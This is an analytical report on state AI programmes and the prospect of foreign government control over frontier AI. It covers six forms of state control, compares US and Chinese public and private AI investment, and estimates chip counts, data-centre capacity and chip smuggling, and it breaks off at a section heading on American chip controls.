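# State AI programmes and the prospect of foreign government control over advanced AI

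## What foreign government control of advanced AI would mean

Foreign government control of advanced AI means that a state other than one's own decides what the most capable AI systems do or who may use them. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems. Both governments fund these companies, restrict what they may sell and to whom, and increasingly direct them, while most other countries use what the companies make. American officials who raise the subject usually mean China, Chinese officials usually mean the United States, and both governments are foreign to nearly everyone else.

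### Frontier systems and what it takes to build one

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A program that only reads X-rays doesn't count, however well it reads them, because its capability isn't general. Frontier systems write software, work through research problems and operate computers on a user's behalf. A company or institute that trains them is called a frontier lab.

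An AI model starts as a network of numbers with no useful content. The developer runs vast amounts of text, code and images through the network, adjusting the numbers to reduce errors in its output, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single desktop hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

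Most American labs therefore keep their weights secret. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that the lab or a cloud company runs, and the lab can log, refuse or stop them. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer gives up that control permanently, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The scarcest ingredient is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI independence could mean for smaller countries, uses a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as its working unit for 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff a quarter to a half. A developer also needs good training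 data and the know-how that builds up inside the leading labs, which money alone does not buy. Better methods help latecomers by halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model.

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order changes with the task. A few weeks earlier, Google's model led the firm's overall index but trailed SpaceXAI's Grok, Meta's Muse and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on a test of office work (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Other Chinese developers near the top include Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which all appear in the October ranking by blind user votes (reproduced in IT之家,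 *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). As a rough measure of scale, American organisations produced 50 major models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to a Stanford University count reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

### Six forms of state control

Much of the public argument uses the term "nationalisation". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes the whole idea, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, from a "soft" kind made up of equity stakes and partnerships. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* more usefully separates the questions of who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final say, and it treats seizure of a company as the extreme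 end of a continuum. Six forms of control should be kept separate, because a government can have one without the others and different records would prove each.

A government can build the system in a state laboratory, with its own researchers and chips. None of the leading models in the rankings above was built this way. In 2024 a US congressional commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines what such a project would need and notes that the president might not have to nationalise any company. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, could let him direct so much compute to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute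 whether the act allows this. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI might be better as a government project but that this does not seem very likely on the current course. Proof of a state laboratory would be a budget, a site with chips and power, scientists on the public payroll and eventually a model that outsiders can test, since an announcement is much weaker evidence.

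Owning shares in an AI developer is a milder form of state involvement. The French state holds shares in Mistral, the best-known European developer, through the public investment bank Bpifrance, according to Agence France-Presse's *Ако изкуственият интелект в Европа се свежда до "Мистрал", загубени сме!*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Share registers and company filings would show a stake, but whether it amounts to control depends on votes, board seats and vetoes. A stake without votes brings in money but gives the government no say over what the company trains.

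Governments can also order developers to do things or forbid them from doing so. Chinese authorities, for example, require developers to file and register their models. A statute, a licence or a penalty is evidence of this kind of control, but the strongest evidence is a case in which a company acted against its commercial interest because officials told it to. Voluntary arrangements are harder to classify. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release, though Buntz notes that they may decline. Yet several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access regardless of the order's wording, which The Cairo Review describes as the beginnings of an informal review process.

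First or sole use means that a government uses a system before others can, or is its only user. Press reports in June 2026 described the US National Security Agency (NSA) using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the company was withholding it from the general public. Contracts and the dates on which officials and ordinary customers got access would establish this form of control. A restricted release does not establish it, because companies hold models back for their own reasons. Google also offered the model that led the October index only to selected users at first.

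A government can decide who abroad may use an AI system without owning shares in its developer or running a laboratory. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Published rules and licence letters are the formal evidence of this form of control, but it is probably the easiest to detect because customers abroad notice at once when a service stops.

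The last form is to obtain a copy without permission. A state's hackers might steal the weights, which would give it the system itself. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, needs no break-in but yields only an approximation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, but it attributes only part of those labs' strong performance to the practice. Logs and forensic traces could prove that copying took place. To call it state control, an investigator would also have to show that the copier worked for a government or gave the result to one. Because the original owner keeps its system, copying alone can help a state catch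 up but not take the lead.

### Three questions in one

"Will a foreign government control advanced AI?" combines three questions, and people who disagree about the answer often have different ones in mind.

A government could use advanced AI to dominate other states only if its country's developers reach the frontier, it can direct them through one of the forms above, and others lack an equal system. If the developers fall short, the government controls only second-rate systems. If they succeed but the government cannot direct them, companies hold the power. If the government directs frontier developers but its rivals have systems just as good, the result is competition between equally armed states, which may be dangerous but is not domination by one of them.

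Because all three answers have to be "yes", the chance of the whole is smaller than the chance of any part. With F for reaching the frontier, C for command and L for others' lack of an equal system:

P(F and C and L) = P(F) × P(C given F) × P(L given F and C)

If each factor is one half, the probability is one in eight. But the second and third factors are conditional, and each step makes the next more likely. A government has more reason to take command of a lab once the lab's models become useful for war or espionage, and a government in command can forbid exports or stop the publication of weights. Estimating the three factors as if they were independent would therefore probably give too low a result.

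"Equal" is the hardest of these terms to define, because how much a gap in capability matters depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Such a gap hardly matters for translating documents, but it might matter for finding flaws in an opponent's software before the opponent can repair them. Writers who expect AI progress to speed up sharply worry that even a short lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals if it chose to.

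### The question from four capitals

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states, because their companies build frontier systems, and all other countries dependent states, because they rely on systems built elsewhere. The two producers hold about ninety per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI, but both still need chips from Taiwanese factories and advanced chipmaking machines from abroad. A dependent state is less exposed if it has downloaded an open-weight model and owns the machines to run it, because no foreign official can switch that model off. However, the developer or its government may decide to withhold the next model.

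In Washington, discussion of foreign government control of advanced AI centres on China. American analysts often describe Chinese labs as nationalised in all but name. On that view, Beijing already commands the labs, and the remaining questions are how close they are to catching up and how to prevent it. The Cairo Review calls this view incomplete. It prefers the term "state steering" for Beijing's use of procurement, data rules, compute and administrative guidance. It also warns that steering too hard could weaken the performance the government wants from the labs, because they depend on gifted engineers, open research and paying customers.

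Chinese analysts reason in much the same way about the United States. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. Observers in Beijing took both facts as proof that the US government will not let a company's principles stand in the way of a national-security claim. American limits on chip sales are a more immediate grievance, and one reason why Chinese developers, as Brookings describes them, talk less about AGI and focus on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. If that account is right, China is partly pursuing different goals from the race to AGI in which Washington sees it as a rival.

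Both producers are foreign to the French government, and one is an ally. President Macron welcomed the American recognition in June that such models can be dangerous, but called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. He wanted democracies to cooperate in keeping the models away from authoritarian regimes. Days later he warned against becoming consumers of a technology made by others, as Lellouche (2026) reports in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* quotes a far-right leader expressing a similar worry. The European Commission has commissioned an Italian-German consortium to develop an advanced model on the EU's public supercomputers.

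The Indian government has less at stake at the frontier and has a different aim. It gives public money and compute to developers such as Sarvam AI, whose models work in Indian languages. It measures success more by use in health care and schools than by rank among the world's best models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that the state may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for its support. He argues that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to rest entirely on private or foreign systems. For India, then, an American company and the American government that can overrule it pose much the same problem. India's own programme still depends on foreign chips and partly on foreign capital.

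### Kinds of evidence

Investment figures show who is paying for chips and researchers, though labs may not yet have spent the money that a government has promised to a fund. Counts of chips and data centres are a better guide to how many large models a country could train or run. Tests of a country's models measure whether its developers have reached the frontier, at least on the tasks tested and for the models that outsiders can try.

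Whether state money and direction help a country develop advanced AI is a separate question. Histories of earlier government computing programmes and statistical studies comparing firms with and without state backing provide some evidence. Laws and orders set out what officials may demand of a company, and recorded events, such as a cut-off of foreign users, show whether officials have used that power. Investigations of theft and copying try to establish who took what and for whom, but part of the evidence usually remains secret.

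No state has yet held AI systems far beyond everyone else's, so there is no direct evidence of what would follow. Theorists reason from assumptions about how states behave and how fast AI improves. War games record what experienced people do in an invented crisis, which may differ from what they would do in a real one. Forecasters put numbers on the same uncertainties, and their forecasts can at least be scored once the date arrives.

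## Investment figures for governments and private companies

Outside investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025. Over the previous twelve years, the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants. Both figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). They are a poor guide to how much governments matter in AI, because they cover different lengths of time and measure different kinds of money. Most comparisons of US and Chinese government spending on AI have similar faults.

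### How Stanford counts

Stanford's researchers calculated the American public total from federal award records by adding up what agencies had obligated, meaning legally committed to a recipient. They count an award only from the point at which AI first appears in it, so an old computing contract that gained an AI component in 2022 doesn't inflate earlier years. Of the $20.4 billion total, grants make up $15.9 billion, contracts $3.9 billion, and "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of deal, about $650 million. The National Science Foundation and the health department each give roughly 40% of the grant money, while the Defense Department dominates the contracts. Most of the total therefore went to scientific and medical research, and probably very little to training frontier systems.

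European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. This figure is too low because it omits grants, which European countries don't publish in a consistent form. It is also inflated by many long-term agreements counted at their maximum value, even if the buyer ends up spending less. Stanford therefore keeps it separate from the American figure. Without grants, the American figure is about $4.6 billion, not far above Europe's.

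Using data from the company Quid, Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers, public share offerings and large firms' spending from their own revenue. The OECD, which counts only venture capital, reports $194 billion for the United States and $13.9 billion for China, a ratio of 14 to 1.

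A few very large deals strongly affect these totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 equalled about a seventh of the American figure. The totals also go out of date quickly. *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, more than Stanford found for the whole of 2025, though the methods differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter.

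### American targets, contracts and defence requests

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up, urged the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts actual spending in fiscal 2025 at about $3.3 billion, or about a fifth of that year's target. Annual doubling implies a figure of $4 billion for fiscal 2023, which is more than the government spent in 2025.

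Even the $3.3 billion depends on who classifies the projects. Stanford's researchers found $5.05 billion in AI grants for 2024, nearly all from civilian agencies. The two figures cover slightly different years, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a search of award records picks up projects an agency might not report as AI research, such as a medical study that uses machine learning.

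CSIS argues that the shortfall matters despite heavy private investment, because public and private research play different roles. Agencies fund early ideas from which no single company can profit, and companies later turn some of those ideas into products. Federal money supported the first AI program in the 1950s and much of the early work on neural networks. If CSIS is right, the ratio of public to private spending is a poor guide to how much public spending matters. But the argument concerns the supply of ideas over decades. If the money were used to build a frontier system, $3.3 billion would buy roughly one of the 100,000-chip clusters that Woodward and Rogoyski use as their unit, leaving nothing for staff.

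Defence contracts raise a different problem, the gap between what an agency has committed and what it might eventually spend. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them. The potential value, if agencies order everything the contracts allow, was $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that. Treating the potential value as spending overstates the amount obligated almost thirteenfold. Denford, Dawson and Desouza's first batch of contracts, which ran to January 2022, had a potential value only about 1.4 times the amount obligated.

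The newest defence figures are larger again. In April 2026 the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) set out a request for $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly chips and data centres that the government would own. It also included $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified, and $0.5 billion for AI projects across the department, bringing the total to $48.9 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a briefing on AI and the armed forces, puts AI-related investment in the whole request at $58.5 billion. Neither figure includes all of the $53.6 billion that the department wants for drones and autonomous systems, up from $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD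 moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Including the drones brings the AI and autonomy part of the department's overview to $102.5 billion, so the total requested for AI can double depending on the definition used.

The Pentagon isn't spending this money yet. The whole $102.5 billion depends on a separate law, outside the yearly spending bills. President Trump urged Republicans to pass that law at once, but Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, said that another such bill was "really not an option", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. About a month before the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, Congress had enacted none of the defence budget, and the fate of this part looked uncertain, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental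 Request* (2026). If spent, the $58.5 billion would be ten times everything that Stanford counted for the entire federal government in 2024, but for now it is a request that shows what the administration wants.

### Chinese guidance funds

The headline figure for Chinese state money is usually the capital of the government guidance funds, which are state funds that invest in favoured industries. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts it at 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) up to the end of 2024. This is the registered capital of 2,178 funds, the amount their partners have committed, and some of it may never be paid in. It includes funds for infrastructure partnerships with private firms, which have little to do with technology. Excluding those leaves 2,023 funds, with 6.44 trillion yuan committed against a target of 10.39 trillion. A news report could cite any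 of these three totals, but none of them measures how much money companies have received.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 guidance funds through up to four layers of other funds to operating companies. The guidance funds had a total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. The study found that 9,623 AI firms had received $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

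Wang writes that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms, but $184 billion is 20% of $912 billion. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, applies a share of 23% to the $912 billion, which would make $210 billion. Most of the difference arises because the $912 billion is the funds' total capital, whereas the 23% is AI's share of the amount invested. If $184 billion is 23% of the amount invested, that amount is about $800 billion. The other $112 billion or so is probably money that the funds had not yet invested or that the researchers could not trace to a company. AI's share of the number of transactions was 24%, so "nearly a quarter" is a fair description of how the funds invest, but $184 billion is the better figure for how much they invested in AI. Taking 23% of the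 7.7 trillion yuan, which gives roughly $250 billion, would be the worst choice, because it counts promised money as if it had been paid and infrastructure funds as if they bought shares in AI firms.

The $184 billion is itself based on a generous definition of AI. The researchers identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million Chinese firms match. Makers of factory robots count the same as frontier labs and far outnumber them. Quid, which uses a narrower definition, found only 1,766 newly funded Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025.

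The figure is too small in other respects. It stops in 2023, before the central government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund in January 2025. Part of that money came from the latest round of the state's semiconductor fund, so adding the two counts some of it twice. The figure also leaves out government purchases of AI of all kinds, which Beraja and colleagues put at $5.6 billion a year, and research spending, for which they cite an estimate of up to $10 billion in 2018. Local governments provide about 80% of Chinese state support for industry, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The guidance fund study includes local funds, but a tally of central government announcements alone would miss most of the money.

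It is also hard to tell which Chinese money is private, because state-owned companies and banks supply part of the guidance funds' capital, and the funds invest through private venture firms. Wang reports that in 2024, when Chinese venture fundraising was near its lowest in a decade, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions from the investors who back venture funds. A financing round led by a private firm may therefore consist largely of state money that arrived through one or two intermediaries. Stanford warns that its figure for private investment in China doesn't account for government-backed funding, but the figure probably includes some of this indirect state money.

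### The comparison in steps

US public spending totalled $20.4 billion over twelve years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, or about 1/170 of private investment in 2025. But public spending grew quickly over the period and reached about $5.9 billion in 2024, more than three times the average. Private investment grew even faster, rising 160% between 2024 and 2025, so using the 2025 figure favours the private side. Stanford's data also allow comparisons over matching years.

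| Federal money | Private investment | Private dollars per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1.7bn (yearly average, 2013–2024) | $285.9bn (2025) | about 170 |
| $5.9bn (2024) | $285.9bn (2025) | about 49 |
| $20.4bn (total, 2013–2024) | $471.4bn (total, 2013–2024) | about 23 |
| $5.9bn (2024) | $109.9bn (2024) | about 19 |

The two ratios that use matching years are the fairest, at around 20 to 1. The gap in the popular comparison is eight or nine times too large.

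China's guidance funds invested $184 billion in AI from 2000 to 2023, or about $7.7 billion a year. That is 62% of the $12.4 billion that private investors put in during 2025. Here too the average is misleading, because the funds' AI investments have climbed steadily since 2015. If they invested nearly all of the money in the last ten years of the period, the yearly rate was closer to $18 billion, well above private investment in 2025. The funds' total also exceeds the $131.8 billion that private investors put in between 2013 and 2025, though the two periods only partly overlap.

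Depending on the method, Chinese guidance funds invested between $0.60 and $1.50 for each dollar of private investment. The American government provided about five cents per private dollar over the same years. A guidance fund buys shares, which it may later sell at a profit, while an American agency that awards a grant does not get the money back. The cost to the Chinese state is therefore only what the funds eventually lose. This difference hardly matters to a company short of cash when the money arrives, but calling the whole $184 billion a subsidy is an overstatement.

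### Company capital expenditure

When Google builds a data centre with its advertising revenue, the spending counts as capital expenditure, not private investment, because no outside investor has put money into an AI company. For the largest firms, capital expenditure is by far the bigger sum. According to Lee, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, up 18%. That is $9.5 billion at the exchange rate in Lee's article, about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so the American companies spent 17 times as much.

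That ratio is too high, partly because it compares different quarters. Alibaba alone spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, more than all three companies together in the previous quarter. The Chinese group also excludes ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of the country's main model developers. Full-year estimates with wider coverage give a much lower ratio. The investment firm Capital Group expects large American technology companies to spend $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion, a ratio of 6.7 to 1, down from 7.5 to 1 in 2025. Goldman Sachs forecast late in 2025 that leading Chinese internet companies would invest 15% to 20% as much as the biggest American cloud firms, a ratio of between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1.

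The United States leads China by 23 to 1 in private investment and by about 7 to 1 in capital expenditure. The second ratio is probably closer to the difference in resources, since China's large technology firms pay for much of their AI work themselves and raise little from venture investors. Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure, because it includes Amazon's warehouses as well as its data centres.

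The two measures can't simply be added together, because the same dollar can appear in both, first as private investment and again as capital expenditure. A lab such as OpenAI raises money from investors and pays much of it to cloud companies to rent computing capacity, and the cloud companies build data centres to meet that demand. In China, state money can similarly pass from a guidance fund to a start-up and on to Alibaba's cloud business.

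### Prices, tax breaks, power and secrecy

All of these comparisons convert yuan into dollars at the market rate, which is right only for things that trade on a world market. Engineers, builders and land cost less in China. If engineers cost half as much as in America, a guidance fund that pays a start-up's salaries gets twice as much work from each dollar as the conversion implies. This adjustment doesn't apply to imported chips, where the conversion may even overstate what Chinese money buys. Lee points out that because of American restrictions, Chinese companies could not get the same computing power for the same money.

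Tax breaks don't appear as spending because they reduce what the government collects. The American CHIPS Act appropriated $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, and that sum excludes its tax credits for chip factories. The three rounds of China's semiconductor fund, which buys shares, approach $100 billion, but Wang notes that this figure excludes the wider system of subsidies and tax preferences around the fund. Comparing the two totals therefore leaves out part of the support that companies receive in each country.

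Discounts on electricity don't change the national investment totals much, though they may well decide which province gets a data centre. A 100,000-chip cluster that draws 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours. If a local government cut the price by three cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator would save about $39 million a year. Over five years, the savings would come to around 5% of the price of the cluster.

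Secrecy is the only flaw in these figures that calculation cannot correct. American procurement records leave out classified contracts, so Stanford's total excludes whatever the intelligence agencies spend on AI. None of the series above includes a figure for what China's People's Liberation Army spends on AI.

### Conclusions that hold under every count

Private spending on AI in the United States far exceeds public spending by any measure. The closest comparison of past spending gives a ratio of 19 to 1. Even if Congress approved the full $58.5 billion defence request and civilian agencies maintained their spending, the federal total would be less than a quarter of private investment in 2025 and about a twelfth of the capital expenditure expected in 2026. The full potential value of all the contracts that Denford and colleagues found, spread over multiple years, is a third of private investment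 in 2025 alone.

The United States as a whole also outspends China, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. China remains behind even on assumptions that strongly favour it. Adding the $184 billion from guidance funds to all Chinese private investment since 2013 gives $316 billion, compared with $778 billion for the United States, including federal money. This reduces the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. Doubling the Chinese total to allow for lower prices raises it to $632 billion, which is still below the American total. Even that adjustment is too generous, because so much of the money buys chips. The real gap is surely larger, because both totals exclude company capital expenditure, which favours the United States by a wide margin.

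The state's share of AI finance is much bigger in China than in the United States. This conclusion depends heavily on the $184 billion figure, which comes from a search using those broad keywords. At the low yearly average of $7.7 billion, Chinese state money equals 62% of private investment, compared with roughly 5% in the United States. The search would have to overstate AI investment more than tenfold for the two shares to be equal. That seems unlikely, though an overstatement of two or three times would not be surprising.

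The figures don't show whether the American or Chinese government spends more on AI. China has probably spent more on the civilian side, since its guidance funds alone averaged more each year than Stanford found for the whole American government in 2024. But both military totals are incomplete, and each government has been weighing a plan that would far exceed its earlier spending. The American plan is the $46 billion for AI infrastructure in a single year. According to Lee, China is considering a network of data centres that would cost around 2 trillion yuan over five years, or about $59 billion a year, though the details are still unsettled.

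## Chip and data-centre counts

The United States leads China in chip count by about as much as it does in capital expenditure. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. This estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into building AI.

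Hardware counts avoid several problems with spending figures. A chip's speed does not depend on the exchange rate at which it was bought, or on whether the money came from a grant, a tax credit, a guidance fund's investment or advertising revenue. Money that a fund has promised does not affect the count until someone uses it to buy chips. But chip makers rarely publish how many they sell, and buyers rarely disclose how many they own, so nearly every count is an estimate.

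### Revenue, customs records and satellite images

The common unit for counting AI chips is the H100-equivalent. A chip with twice the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, counts as two. Epoch AI warns that real performance also depends on the task. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the unit probably overstates the real performance of Huawei's chips.

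Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip numbers from the company's quarterly revenue. Its analysts use executives' remarks to investors to split the revenue among chip models, then divide each share by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025. Compared with his figures, Epoch AI's count was about 8% too high for one generation of chips and 15% too low for the next. Google's chips are harder to count because the analysts must rely on remarks by Broadcom, the supplier. They estimate a total of almost 4 million H100-equivalents for Google, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' estimates, so mistakes are harder to catch.

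The institute can't tell from revenue where chips went, so it uses customs records and data on domestic production for national shares, and satellite images for single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The analysts counted a building as operational once its structure was complete and the images showed coloured blurs on the cooling-tower fans, a sign that the fans were turning. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment and the number of chips from the power, with help from company disclosures. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the rate reported for the district. An error at any of these steps would affect the final estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts in August 2026.

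By September 2026 the satellite work covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Coverage of China is thinner, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

An official Chinese figure offers a rough check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI capacity in mid-2025 and that the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and at the precision used in that count it equals about 1,000 H100s. The forecast therefore comes to about a million H100-equivalents, close to the institute's estimate of what Chinese companies owned, though the two counts may not cover the same machines.

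### Who owns the chips

Private owners' share of the capacity in known AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI found that private clusters had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year and public ones by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of private to public capacity rose by half every year. The public sector's share fell even though it was building faster than it ever had. Secret government clusters would be missing from the data.

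Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any single leading American owner.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | about 20 million | some not yet installed |
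| Five largest American owners | about 14 million | includes capacity they rent out |
| Google alone | about 5 million | about half serves its cloud business |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | rented, so also in the owners' totals |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad |
| Smuggled into China | about 660,000 | range 290,000 to 1.6 million |

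The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute, while Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute. A country's total compute therefore overstates what it is putting into frontier systems. This also applies to China, where many companies share a stock of compute not much larger than what OpenAI alone was renting.

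### China's own chips

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the high end of Huawei's error range and the low end of Nvidia's, the figure would be only 6%.

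The tightest limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 use up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory and some smuggled in during 2025. Chinese factories supply enough for only about 240,000. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made memory.

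Single sites show a similar gap. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth as many as Colossus 2.

### Smuggled chips and rented capacity

Chinese companies have two ways round the shortage, one illegal under American law and one that was legal for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the illegal trade by two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. The analysts discounted these allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, then scaled up the result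 to account for undiscovered schemes. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

At the low end of that range, smuggling is a useful supplement to China's legal supply, but at the high end it has brought in more computing power than legal purchases and domestic production combined. The range is wide mainly because the analysts guessed that anywhere from 10% to 80% of the trade is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates draw on the same 2024 study of Chinese dealers.

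Trade records are better corroboration. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference for Malaysia alone would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the 5% of AI compute that Chinese companies own and the 10% that ended up in China, because the ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's legal supply gives a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 9% of the world total.

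Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* pointed out in January 2025 that a company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet as easily as chips in its own basement. The Singaporean firm Megaspeed rented out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself. Neither the ownership count nor the smuggling estimate includes rented capacity, so both understate what Chinese labs could use.

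### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

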